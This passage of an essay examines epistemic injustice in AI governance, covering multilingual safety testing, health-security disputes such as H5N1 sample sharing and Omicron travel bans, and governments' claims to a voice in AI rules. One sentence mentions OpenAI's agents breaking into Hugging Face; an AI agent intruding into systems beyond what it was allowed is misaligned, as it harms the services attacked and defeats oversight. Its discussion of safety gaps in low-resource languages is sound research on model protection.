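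Training in more languages seems to help, but the evidence is mixed. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, took two Llama models without safeguards and trained them to refuse harmful requests. After English-only training, the larger model still gave harmful answers to 9.1% of such requests in six lower-resource European languages. After training in twelve languages, the figure was 0.8%. But the twelve-language training used twelve times as many examples, and the smaller model gave harmful answers less often after English-only training (3.3%) than after twelve-language training (6.0%). A fairer comparison would hold the number of examples constant.

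### Why literal translation misses local harms

A translated prompt can test whether a safeguard that works in English also works in Telugu, but it can't reveal a danger that the prompt's original writer never thought of. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, one of which documents a model that, in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. Someone writing an English benchmark would be unlikely to ask about products sold only in Hausa-speaking markets, so a translation of that benchmark would probably miss the danger.

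An ordinary word may also be an insult in some regions. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which people in South-East Asia use as an insult for someone of Asian descent who, in the speaker's view, has abandoned their own culture for a Western one. A filter built from a literal translation of a list of English slurs would miss it.

Sometimes a translated prompt no longer tests anything. The Canadian institute, which handled Cantonese, judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the models to violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping with the request would not have been a violation.

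Vij and colleagues conclude that testers should adapt prompts to each language and culture. This makes differences in scores harder to interpret, because a prompt rewritten for Nairobi is no longer the same test as one written for London. Testers could use a shared set of prompts to compare languages and a separate local set to look for dangers that the shared set omits.

### Was Kenya's part in the test "extractive"?

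Kenya's institute graded the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In a paper from November 2026, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, classify this role as "extractive collaboration". They ask two questions about any evaluation:

- Who has design authority, meaning the power to decide which harms to test, how to score the answers and how to analyse the results?
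- Who has infrastructure authority, meaning control of the computing power, data, funding and access to models?

A collaboration is extractive, in their sense, if outsiders control the infrastructure and at least part of the design, while the African partners supply labour, data or limited advice on design. The ten-language test meets these criteria. Singapore ran the models for all ten languages on its own platform, wrote the grading guide and led the analysis. The institutes discussed the harm categories together but used Singapore's tools to apply them. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya could have rerun the test or continued it alone.

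They applied the same questions to eleven other African projects. Only two of the twelve gave African researchers a high degree of independence: a Ugandan study of speech recognition and a South African study of how AI models detect sentiment in text. In both, the researchers controlled the infrastructure as well as the design.

Kenya had more say in the network's next joint test, in July 2025, for which it wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. The lead institutes still ran the models and set the scoring. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, so the people best placed to notice the errors had little control over the graders.

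"Extractive" suggests that others took something from Kenya for their own benefit, but the criteria measure who had control, not who benefited. Kenyan staff are named co-authors of both papers. Canada, a rich country, had nearly the same role as Kenya, so by the same criteria its part would be extractive too. It translated prompts, graded answers and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, and Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model in any of the joint tests. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the records cannot show whether either country chose its role, and that some activities may have gone unrecorded. "Dependent" would describe Kenya's position more accurately, because when a developer updates a model, Kenya may have to wait for someone else to find out whether it is still safe in Swahili.

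The institutes let the verdicts of Kenya's graders on Swahili answers override the machine's, so the graders did not suffer a credibility deficit either.

### Which of these problems fits Fricker's account?

A lack of safety tests in Hausa is a gap in evidence, but it is not in itself a testimonial injustice, because it does not involve anyone disbelieving a Hausa speaker. The gap could result from testimonial injustice if prejudiced reviewers keep rejecting sound research on such languages. Yong and colleagues found that safety papers on a single language other than English were 46% more likely than English-only papers to appear at a workshop instead of a main conference. Prejudice might explain this, but so might smaller studies or the popularity of workshops on specialised topics, and the review covers only accepted papers. Researchers could test for prejudice by sending reviewers two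 versions of one paper that differ only in whether the language studied is English or Nepali.

Unequal protection can be a grave injustice without being an epistemic one. A Swahili speaker who receives dangerous instructions is harmed as the user of a faulty product. The loss of helpful answers that Yoon and colleagues measured is closer to Fricker's subject, because those users receive worse information. It could count as distributive epistemic injustice, but it is neither testimonial nor hermeneutical injustice.

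Being excluded from defining harm fits Fricker's account best, because it is a form of hermeneutical marginalisation. Benchmarks, like vocabulary, limit what assessors notice. The prompts in the joint test came from existing datasets, including one from Meta and one from a Japanese research institute. Kenya's institute helped discuss the categories, so it was only partly excluded, but other Swahili speakers seem to have had no part in choosing the categories.

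Marginalisation becomes hermeneutical injustice only when it leaves people unable to make an important experience understood. Neither Vij and colleagues nor Adan and colleagues describes a harm that Swahili speakers could not explain to the other institutes. When Kenya could add its own tasks, it chose fraud, phishing and impersonation, which testers everywhere already understand. The danger of toxic products sold in Hausa-speaking markets is just as easy to explain. In these cases the assessors lacked examples and local priorities, not concepts. The case for injustice would be stronger if speakers of a language had a settled idea, such as the collective privacy that experts described to Oguine and colleagues, and testers had no category for it.

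On this evidence, the dominance of English is mainly a gap in evidence combined with unequal protection. It also involves some hermeneutical marginalisation, but nobody has yet shown that this has caused hermeneutical injustice. Governments share responsibility for the gap with researchers. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* and found that governments recognise the need for AI in local languages but do not require developers to provide it.

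### In defence of a common language

A common language also helps more people take part in the research. Testers in Nairobi, Seoul and Paris could compare results and check each other's work because they could all read English. A Kenyan scientist who learns one foreign language can read and respond to research from dozens of countries.

This is a good reason to write in English, but not to test only in English. Yong and colleagues counted the languages that researchers studied, not the languages they wrote in. Onuoha and colleagues wrote their audit of Hausa and Swahili data in English, which doesn't make it less useful to Hausa speakers.

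Machine translation strengthens the defence. It helped nine government offices prepare thousands of prompts, which would have taken human translators much longer. It can also improve protection. Lemofouet and colleagues report that, for most low-resource languages, software that first translates a text into English detects toxic content better than software that checks the original. But they also report that adding crudely translated training data made a local content filter in Singapore worse. Translation seems to work best for harms that English speakers would recognise.

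Better translation could also let a clinic report a fault in an AI system without first finding an English speaker. But translation tends to be worst in languages with the least data, whose speakers need it most. According to flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes machine translation errors in clinical settings involving Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Smallpox became syphilis, gonorrhoea became diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics became intravenous insecticides.

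Suppose a Tigrinya-speaking clinic warns international assessors about a diagnostic system, and the same kind of software mistranslates its report to say that nurses gave patients intravenous insecticides. The assessors conclude that the clinic is incompetent and disregard its warning. The clinic has received far less credibility than it deserves, but this is an innocent error if the assessors had no reason to doubt the translation. It would be testimonial injustice if they believed the sentence only because they already thought poorly of African nurses.

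The English sentence may be fluent, so the assessors may see no sign of a mistake. Anyone who reads both languages could spot it in minutes if the clinic's original report came with the translation.

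## What did critics of global health security find, and does it hold for AI?

Arguments about whose evidence counts are much older in health than in AI, because laboratories have shared influenza viruses through the World Health Organization (WHO) for more than half a century. The sharpest of these arguments have arisen in global health security, the effort to protect countries from outbreaks that cross borders.

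### Who gets the credit, and whose concepts

Bhakuni and Abimbola (2021), in *Epistemic injustice in academic global health*, find both of Fricker's injustices in health research. They keep the term "credibility deficit" but replace "hermeneutical marginalisation" with "interpretive marginalisation", because more people understand the word "interpretive". They look for each problem in the standpoint researchers write from ("pose") and the audience researchers write for ("gaze").

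Scientists in poorer countries often collect samples and do fieldwork while their foreign partners analyse the data and build the theories. If the local scientists are named as authors, they tend to appear in the middle of the list, although the first and last places mark ownership in this field. Editors may also think less of a paper because of where its authors work. Gaze, meaning the audience that research is written for, matters when leading journals prefer studies of many countries to studies of one, or when researchers publish findings about a community in journals that nobody there reads. Researchers also commonly justify a new study by a gap in the literature, which overlooks what people who live with the problem already know.

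The best example of interpretive marginalisation comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo. Epidemiologists blamed the spread of Ebola there on mistrust, which kept people from using the vaccines and medical care on offer. The anthropologist Eugene Richardson objected that this explanation was incomplete. When asked, people in the country traced their mistrust to its history and to the forces that had shaped the disease. A health service that knows this history might find out whom people trust and work through them, rather than just print more leaflets. Bhakuni and Abimbola want local explanations considered alongside other perspectives, because insiders can miss what comes from outside.

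Prejudice isn't needed to explain some of their other examples. A senior researcher who takes first place on a paper may fully believe the colleague who gathered the data. One incentive, described in *Rewriting the byline* (2025), is that the American Medical Association counts a published article towards its continuing education award only if the doctor is its first or last author. Money matters too, since low-income countries received 0.2% of health research grants in 2020. Even among 197 publications about decolonising global health and its partnerships, 70% had authors only from rich countries and 7.6% only from low- and middle-income countries. People who write on that subject are unlikely to think that African or Asian colleagues have nothing to say, so career incentives and funding probably account for much of the pattern. Experiments that switched the country on a paper also found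 little or no effect on how strong readers judged its evidence to be.

Pratt and de Vries (2023), in *Where is knowledge from the global South*, complain that such work relies on Fricker and neglects the wider literature on justice and decolonisation, much of it from the Global South. They draw from that literature the point that where scholars live does not determine whose ideas they use. An African ethicist trained entirely on European theory may reason from it as a European would, so counting nationalities would miss part of the problem.

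In a short piece for the University of Oslo, Abimbola extends the argument from research to global health governance, a term with three meanings. The first is the bodies that govern health in a globalised world, such as WHO, which Abimbola holds responsible for knowledge systems that favour what distant groups value. The second is the effect on health of institutions outside the health sector, such as the publishing industry, which Abimbola says keeps out local journals by raising barriers to entry and branding them as predators. The third is the arrangements needed to reach goals such as equal access to medicines, which should include fair rules for producing and using knowledge. The piece describes no case of a health body disbelieving a government. Three well-known disputes can be used to check whether such disbelief was the problem.

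### Indonesia's influenza samples

By late 2006, Indonesia had reported more human cases and deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. It had been sending virus samples to WHO's influenza network free of charge, but stopped that December. *Haggling over viruses* (Elbe, 2010) reports that Indonesia had discovered the network was passing its samples to Western drug companies. The companies developed vaccines from them and offered these to Indonesia at prices it could not afford for 220 million people. WHO's own guidelines ruled out sending samples beyond the network without the consent of the country they came from. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without such consent.

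Foreign scientists did not doubt Indonesia's evidence. They wanted more of it, because they could not track how the virus was changing without the samples. Indonesia's main complaint was like that of a farmer whose wheat is taken without payment, who is wronged but not as a knower. In *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008), its officials made this complaint by appealing to a country's sovereignty over its biological materials, openness about how the virus-sharing system worked, and equity between rich and poor nations.

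The minister who led the protest, Siti Fadilah Supari, did meet with disbelief. She accused the United States of diverting samples to make biological weapons, a charge that Elbe calls outlandish, and Western commentators speculated that her motives were selfish. Some of them may have been prejudiced, but Indonesian officials interviewed in 2008 suspected her motives too. Some thought she was distracting from other failures, and others pointed out that standing up to the West was popular. Her charge about weapons was a fair reason to doubt her on that subject, but not to doubt the complaint about vaccines, which anyone could check against WHO's guidelines and the patent applications.

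Indonesia's case more closely resembles hermeneutical injustice, but Indonesia lacked a legal rule in its favour rather than a concept for expressing its claim. It based the claim on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that gives countries control over their biological resources. Fidler finds the fit poor, because the treaty protects things that communities have cultivated or conserved, and Indonesia wanted to be rid of the virus. The International Health Regulations, which WHO's members had revised in 2005, required states to provide "public health information". The United States argued that this covered samples and that states could not set preconditions for sharing them. A state that wanted something in return had to borrow its argument from a treaty about plants and animals, much as the Sarayaku had to present their relation to the forest as property. Even so, everyone understood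 what Indonesia meant, and most developing countries supported it.

Conflicting interests are enough to explain the dispute, without any epistemic injustice. Elbe adds that fear sharpened the conflict. Once Western governments treated H5N1 as a threat to national security, they rushed to stockpile vaccines and drugs. Poorer countries could see that they would go without, and Indonesia could see that its samples had become valuable enough to bargain with. The fear also brought benefits, including $2.7 billion in pledges to prepare for a pandemic. Withholding the samples put people everywhere at risk, including Indonesians. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* calls the refusal potentially dangerous for global public health, though Indonesia resumed some sharing in September 2007.

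### Travel bans after Omicron

Scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified a heavily mutated coronavirus in November 2021, and South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November. WHO named it Omicron two days later. By then, Britain had announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five nearby countries, and the United States soon barred most travellers from eight countries in the region. South Africa's foreign ministry protested that the bans punished the country for its skill in detecting variants.

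The ministry suffered no credibility deficit over the variant. Foreign governments took its report as a warning and acted on it within days. A country in this position is harmed because others believe it. If it kept the next variant to itself, that would not be testimonial smothering in Dotson's sense either, because it would be staying silent in the expectation that a competent audience would penalize it.

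Uncertainty explains the bans well for the first few days, when nobody knew how dangerous Omicron was and a ban might have given governments time to prepare. It explains the choice of countries less well. Dutch scientists found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa reported the variant, and Belgium found it in a traveller arriving from Egypt, but the United States kept its routes to Europe open. Prejudice against African countries could account for this, but southern Africa also had far more known cases, and closing routes to Europe would have cost the American economy much more.

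Two other episodes come closer to testimonial injustice. In one, Canada required people arriving from South Africa and several other African countries to first get a negative test in a third country. It had acted on sequencing by South African laboratories but would not accept their routine tests, which are simpler. Evidence of forged certificates would have been a sound reason for the rule, but an assumption that African paperwork is unreliable would not.

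In the other episode, South African doctors and scientists reported in December that Omicron was causing less severe illness than earlier variants. The vaccine researcher Shabir Madhi later told the BBC that rich countries readily accepted bad news from South Africa but were sceptical of good news, and called this racism. There was a legitimate reason for scepticism, because South Africans are younger on average than Europeans and many had already had COVID-19, so the same virus might have been deadlier in Britain. False reassurance can also cause more deaths than a false alarm, which justifies asking anyone for stronger evidence of good news. Officials' scepticism would be prejudiced if they accepted equally early good news from a country such as Denmark, after allowing for differences in age and immunity. The idea of testimonial injustice is more useful here than in the other two disputes,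 because it identifies what an investigator would have to compare.

### The index that put the United States first

In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100. At a press conference in February 2020, President Trump cited the ranking as a sign that the country was ready. The United States went on to record more COVID-19 deaths than any other country.

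Haider and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between countries' index scores and how quickly they detected COVID-19 or how many people died of it. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) reported in *The Lancet* that, across 177 countries, the scores had no meaningful link to rates of infection or death among the infected. They also found fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another.

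However, a better-prepared country can look worse in official figures because it records more of its deaths. Suppose a disease kills 100 people per million in a country that records 90% of those deaths, and 200 per million in a country that records 20%. The official figures will be 90 and 40. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, instead used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, and adjusted for the age of each population. On that measure, countries with higher scores did better. The *Lancet* study had also tried to correct for age and undercounting, so the value of the index remains in dispute. Whichever study is right, the United States did worse than its first-place ranking suggested.

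Anyone who trusted the ranking too much gave American institutions a credibility excess. Prejudice may have contributed, but a simpler explanation is that laboratories, laws and written plans are easy to score, and rich countries have more of them. It is much harder to score in advance whether leaders will use them and whether people will follow advice. Even the makers of the index had warned that no country was fully prepared.

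Razavi, Erondu and Okereke (2020) objected that the Global Health Security Index's definition of preparedness leaned towards the priorities of rich countries. If health workers who had fought Ebola in West Africa had chosen the indicators, they might have given more weight to public trust. Their exclusion, if it was unfair, would be hermeneutical marginalisation. But they could explain why trust matters, and no one needed a new concept to understand them. The index had a validity problem because it didn't measure what its users wanted to know.

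### What reform achieved

WHO's members agreed to build a stockpile of H5N1 vaccine, but they could not agree on a new system for sharing viruses before the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* recounts how the same dispute over access returned during that pandemic. In 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which vaccine makers that receive samples sign contracts with WHO promising benefits in return, such as a share of the vaccine they produce in a pandemic. Indonesia's protest had thus changed the rules, but the framework covers only influenza, so it did nothing for countries that could not get COVID-19 vaccines.

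The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO's members vote, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not bind any country yet. Countries can sign it only after the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). The annex would require countries to share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data quickly, and would give them access to the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines.

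Negotiators missed their first deadline, and in May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder 2026) compares the two main proposals. Under the African countries' model, the countries that provide samples and raw data keep control of them, and users must accept binding obligations early on. The European Union would instead connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules. Both proposals include binding contracts and a permanent identifier for tracing each sample's origin, but they differ over who holds the data and when users' obligations begin. Industrialised countries argue that requiring full contracts from the earliest stage of research would slow it down and push scientists to bypass the system.

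Developing countries have continued to insist on contracts. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Indonesia, speaking for a group of mostly developing countries in November 2026, said no country wants its response to depend on charity. That ninth round of talks ended without agreement, though the Brazilian ambassador reported considerable progress on access and benefits. *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (News.at, 2026) lists further rounds for January, February and March. The negotiators aim to finish in time for the Assembly in May 2027.

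Some supporters of equal access think the bargain itself is a mistake. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that control over samples gives countries little leverage, because manufacturers can often get the pathogen elsewhere. In 2016, for example, Brazilian law delayed access to Zika samples from the outbreak there, but *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* reports that the virus then reached Puerto Rico, where American researchers could collect it easily. Love would enforce sharing when companies ask governments for permission to sell their products. Pakistan gave a partial answer in November, arguing that finding a pathogen somewhere is not the same as getting it quickly, lawfully and with a record of where it came from.

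These reforms treat the problem as unfair exchange. That fits Indonesia's complaint, but better terms for sharing pathogens would not stop governments from closing their borders to the next country that reports a variant, or make them take its good news seriously.

### Outbreak evidence and AI evidence

An outbreak can begin anywhere, so any state may hold a sample that all the others need. Evidence about frontier AI is much more concentrated, because a few companies hold the models, the logs and the results of internal tests. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a health ministry in Zambia had no evidence to contribute, even if assessors were willing to listen.

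For dangers of this kind, the leading states are in Indonesia's position. They and their companies control material that other countries need to protect themselves, and they can refuse to share it on grounds of property or security. The argument against Indonesia, that withholding evidence of a common danger puts everyone at risk, then applies to them too. Incident reports and test results are a better counterpart to virus samples than model weights are, because anyone who obtains the weights can misuse the model. Non-leading states could reasonably demand these reports and results without claiming to have been disbelieved.

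Evidence of deployment harm, by contrast, arises wherever people use a system. A developer's logs may show that a chatbot told a patient to rest, but only the clinic's staff know that she had a heart attack the next day. For this kind of evidence, the main premise of global health security, that every state may have evidence the others lack, holds for AI too.

Indonesia's bargaining would work less well for AI. Its samples were the raw material for a product that companies wanted to sell, whereas a clinic's record of an AI system's failures threatens sales, so a developer might be content for a ministry to keep it secret. Love's alternative fits AI better, because a government has the most leverage when it decides whether to buy a system or allow it on the market. Scarcity is also less of an obstacle, because a developer that repairs a fault can usually send the repair to every user at little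 extra cost, while in a pandemic a dose sent to Jakarta is unavailable to London. Repairs for a single language are an exception, since somebody has to pay for work that helps few customers.

Credibility matters more for AI than it did for H5N1. A foreign laboratory can sequence a virus without trusting the people who sent it, but a ministry's report that an AI system harmed patients rests on local records and judgement. South Africa's reports that Omicron was mild did too. The ministry can make its report more like a virus sample by including the exact prompts, the answers and the version of the model, so that assessors can try to reproduce the failure. They would still have to trust the clinic's account of what happened to the patients.

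The Omicron travel bans suggest that a country could also suffer for giving an accurate warning about AI. Investors might decide that its hospitals are badly run, or the developer might withdraw the product there and keep selling it elsewhere. These reactions would make even less sense than the travel bans, because Omicron was at least more common in southern Africa at first, while a chatbot sold in forty countries may have the same fault in all of them. The country that reports the fault first may be the only one that checked for it. Before treating a failure as local, assessors should ask where else the product is in use.

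Rankings of countries' readiness for AI could repeat the mistake of 2019 if they count laws, institutes and strategies without measuring whether people are safer. Counting reported incidents instead would have the same problem as counting COVID-19 deaths, because a country that looks for failures will seem more dangerous than one that does not. A fair comparison would need an estimate of how many failures each country misses, and hardly anyone has begun to make one for AI.

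## Can governments misuse the charge of epistemic injustice?

When Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples, some of its own officials suspected the health minister of using a sound complaint about vaccines to distract from other failures. A government could use a complaint of epistemic injustice in the same way, especially if it claims to speak for people who cannot safely contradict it.

Suppose a government runs a face-recognition system that keeps mistaking members of a minority for wanted criminals. Journalists from the minority report the wrongful arrests, and the police arrest the journalists too. The foreign minister then tells an international meeting that rich countries have never listened to the country's people about the harms of AI. That may well be true, but the speech may also win the government a seat on the committee that decides what counts as an AI harm, where its delegate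 can prevent any discussion of wrongful arrests.

### Speaking for people who appointed nobody

In *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, Townsend and Lupin (2021) argue that a spokesperson must have the group's authority and intend to speak for it, and that the audience must recognise both facts. They reject the philosopher Wendy Salkin's view that the audience's recognition is enough for informal representatives. If it were, officials could obtain a community's consent by talking only to members willing to give it.

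Townsend and Lupin take their main examples from REDD+, a UN climate programme that helps developing countries protect forests. In Uganda, the organisations responsible for consulting local communities divided people by trade, into groups such as bricklayers and charcoal dealers, and invited "representatives" whom nobody had chosen. In Nigeria, the organisers invited a few villagers who seemed typical. The communities had a right to be consulted as communities, but these consultations made it appear that they had spoken when they had not. Townsend and Lupin suspect that the organisers imagined the communities as so uniform that any member could speak for all, though they admit this is hard to establish.

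This mistake can also silence the person who is taken for a representative. "Jay", an Aboriginal civil servant in Australia, used to tell colleagues, "You need to go out and ask Aboriginal people yourself." They kept treating his opinions as the Indigenous perspective, and eventually he responded to their questions with a blank face. A Kenyan scientist on an AI panel might do the same if colleagues keep asking what Africa thinks.

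Unlike Jay, the foreign minister wants the role. The minister has authority to speak for the state, for example about which treaties it will sign, but the minority never authorised the government to describe the arrests. If the committee treats the speech as the minority's testimony, its members will think they have already heard from the minority and will be less likely to look for the journalists.

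### Elite capture

Even a spokesperson the group chose may serve its most privileged members. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò discusses elite capture, which occurs when a group's most advantaged people control political agendas and resources.

Táíwò gives the example of a journalist named Helen, who had dropped a story because she did not know what it was like to be Black, and who offered Táíwò her notes. Táíwò is Black but did not grow up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. American immigration law had favoured skilled workers like Táíwò's parents, whose advantages helped their child reach a university post. These facts made Táíwò's life unlike the lives in the story, but they also made Táíwò someone a journalist would call. Táíwò notes that about 112,000 Nigerian Americans have advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than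 a dollar a day.

Similar filters affect who attends international AI meetings. A delegate from a poor country needs a visa, a travel budget and usually good English. A market trader who was refused a loan by a lender's software may not have these. Táíwò accepts that deferring to whoever is in the room is often better than what came before, since that person may know more than anyone else there. But if the others defer as a rule, they stop asking who is missing.

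Táíwò instead proposes building institutions that gather information, as residents of Flint did after officials dismissed their complaints about the water. They worked with scientists who had laboratories, gave their neighbours sampling kits and exposed a fraudulent official report that had left out two contaminated samples. The emergency manager who had overseen the switch to river water was African American, like many residents, but that did not make him their spokesperson.

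Assessors could treat the foreign minister's speech similarly. They could ask for the arrest records and test the system on photographs that members of the minority supply, rather than defer to the minister or walk out.

### China's call for a greater voice

Chinese officials make arguments that resemble the philosophers', though they do not use the term "epistemic injustice". The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for more "representation and voice" for developing countries. Deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu told a UN meeting that AI governance cannot become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations" (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). President Xi Jinping went further in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, and spoke of the need to "prevent creating new historical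 injustice in AI".

These statements come closest to a complaint of hermeneutical marginalisation, because they concern who helps make the rules. They are not complaints of testimonial injustice, since none describes a warning that assessors disbelieved.

They are also mainly about the rights of countries. The Initiative demands equal rights for every country, whatever its "social system", and opposes using AI to interfere in other states' internal affairs. Xi wants AI to respect "the uniqueness of cultures of different countries". This makes it easy to overlook a minority whose culture differs from its government's. The organisers in Uganda and Nigeria may have made the same mistake on a smaller scale. But the Initiative also welcomes civil organisations and individuals into AI governance, and opposes discrimination by ethnicity or belief.

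Critics sometimes connect such language with "discourse power", the usual translation of *huayuquan*. The Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议* by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses a different word for "voice", *fayanquan*, which means a right to speak. But discourse power is the Chinese political idea closest to epistemic injustice, and it suggests why a government might want a voice.

According to DigiChina's *‘Discourse Power’ or the ‘Right to Speak’* (2022), the last syllable of *huayuquan* ("discourse power") can mean either "right" or "power". When Chinese writers mean a right, their claims can resemble Fricker's. Lu Wei, who later headed China's internet regulator, wrote in 2010 that China should ensure that every country has equal discourse power. Other writers mean power, such as Zhang Zhizhou, a professor who argued in a Communist Party newspaper in 2017 that China already had the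 right and the channels to express itself and now needed more power. DFRLab's *Chinese discourse power* (2022) reports that Chinese government scholars distinguish a "power to speak" from a "power to be heard", which includes getting an audience to accept the message.

Chen's *Discourse Power* describes how the idea of discourse power changed the way Chinese officials understood criticism. After unrest in Tibet in 2008, foreigners condemned China's human rights record, and a growing number of Chinese officials and scholars attributed this to China's weak discourse power. In that explanation, the Chinese state is the party that nobody listens to, and what Tibetans had to say is left out.

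In 2021 Xi told the Party's leaders that China needed discourse power that "matches our comprehensive national power and international status". By contrast, Fricker's standard is that credibility should match the evidence. If influence matched national power, a small country with an excellent testing laboratory would still be ignored.

### Whom does WAICO speak for?

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xi called the organization China's answer to "the call of the Global South".

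The signatures allow WAICO to speak for 29 of the UN's 193 member governments. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (Chatham House, 2026) places all 29 in the Global South, but they include Russia, and a contributor to *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (CEIAS, 2026) points out that they also include Serbia and Belarus. Two months before the signing, *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) found that developing countries had not explicitly endorsed China's diplomatic push on AI, although they used Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars. These countries also have differing interests. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), by two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, emphasises the gaps in capability among them.

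China is a leading state in AI. In August, Chatham House reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third on one index, behind two of Anthropic's. China therefore has a developer's interests as well as those it shares with countries that buy their AI abroad. Chatham House also says that when Chinese officials call for AI to stay under "human control", they effectively mean control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration.

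Governments may still have good reasons to join WAICO. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly brings together cooperation that was already under way. A government that joins for the training does not necessarily accept China's account of what AI harm is.

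A host can also obscure what its guests think. The Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) summarizes together the speeches by the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN Secretary-General, and says that all four "echoed the initiatives and steps proposed by President Xi". They may have done so, but the original speeches are a better guide to what each of them asked for.

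### Russia and "technological neocolonialism"

Russia's complaint about "technological neocolonialism" is further from the philosophers' argument. At face value, the phrase is about dependence on foreign technology and who profits from it, much like the digital colonialism that Mudeyi and Effoduh describe. A country can be dependent in this way even if assessors believe everything it reports. The complaint would be one of epistemic injustice only if Russia also claimed that dependence stops people from being believed or from helping to shape the concepts of AI harm.

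Assessors can check the economic part of a complaint against contracts, prices and treaties, whoever makes it. But a Russian official who condemns colonial relationships should expect questions about Ukraine, which Russia invaded in 2022.

### Why the United States opposed the UN Scientific Panel

The United States did not demand a vote when the General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel in August 2025. It could have, since it demanded one on an unrelated resolution the same day and was the only country to vote against that resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

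The United States demanded a vote on 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* gives the result as 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

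The American representative objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said it should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

The United States was appealing to sovereignty, as China often does, rather than alleging epistemic injustice, but its objection deserves the same scrutiny. The Panel cannot regulate anything itself, and human rights is among the subjects it covers. An American official could fairly reply that scientific assessments often lead to rules, and that the Dialogue exists to discuss governance.

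The United States also has an obvious interest here. American institutions produced more notable AI models in 2025 than the rest of the world combined, and their government may prefer that no outside body assess them. Basu reports that the diplomatic part of the administration's AI plan is limited to countering Chinese influence in international bodies. A White House adviser said in New Delhi in 2026 that the government wants the world to use "the American AI stack", meaning American chips, models and software. Basu also argues that the United States promoted both democratic values and the interests of Western companies when it shaped the rules of the early internet. Governments can thus serve their own interests by appealing to freedom as easily as by appealing to justice.

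### Epistemic sovereignty

Some scholars think the remedy for epistemic injustice is more sovereignty. Mdhlane and Masisi (2026), in *From epistemic injustice to epistemic justice*, argue that AI ethics frameworks look neutral but reproduce inequality when governments in the Global South adopt them uncritically. They propose "epistemic sovereignty" as a goal for decolonising AI governance. The phrase suggests that people have a right to decide what counts as knowledge and harm, rather than have foreign companies and institutions decide for them.

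Mdhlane and Masisi are concerned about states, communities and researchers, but these can disagree, and whichever is sovereign decides how harms are described. If a community is sovereign, the people of Sarayaku decide how to describe what they would lose to oil drilling, and assessors have to ask them. If the government is sovereign, its foreign minister can dismiss "wrongful arrest" as a Western concept that does not suit a society that values harmony. Assessors anxious not to impose foreign ideas might then drop the subject, leaving the minority facing arrest with no one to report to.

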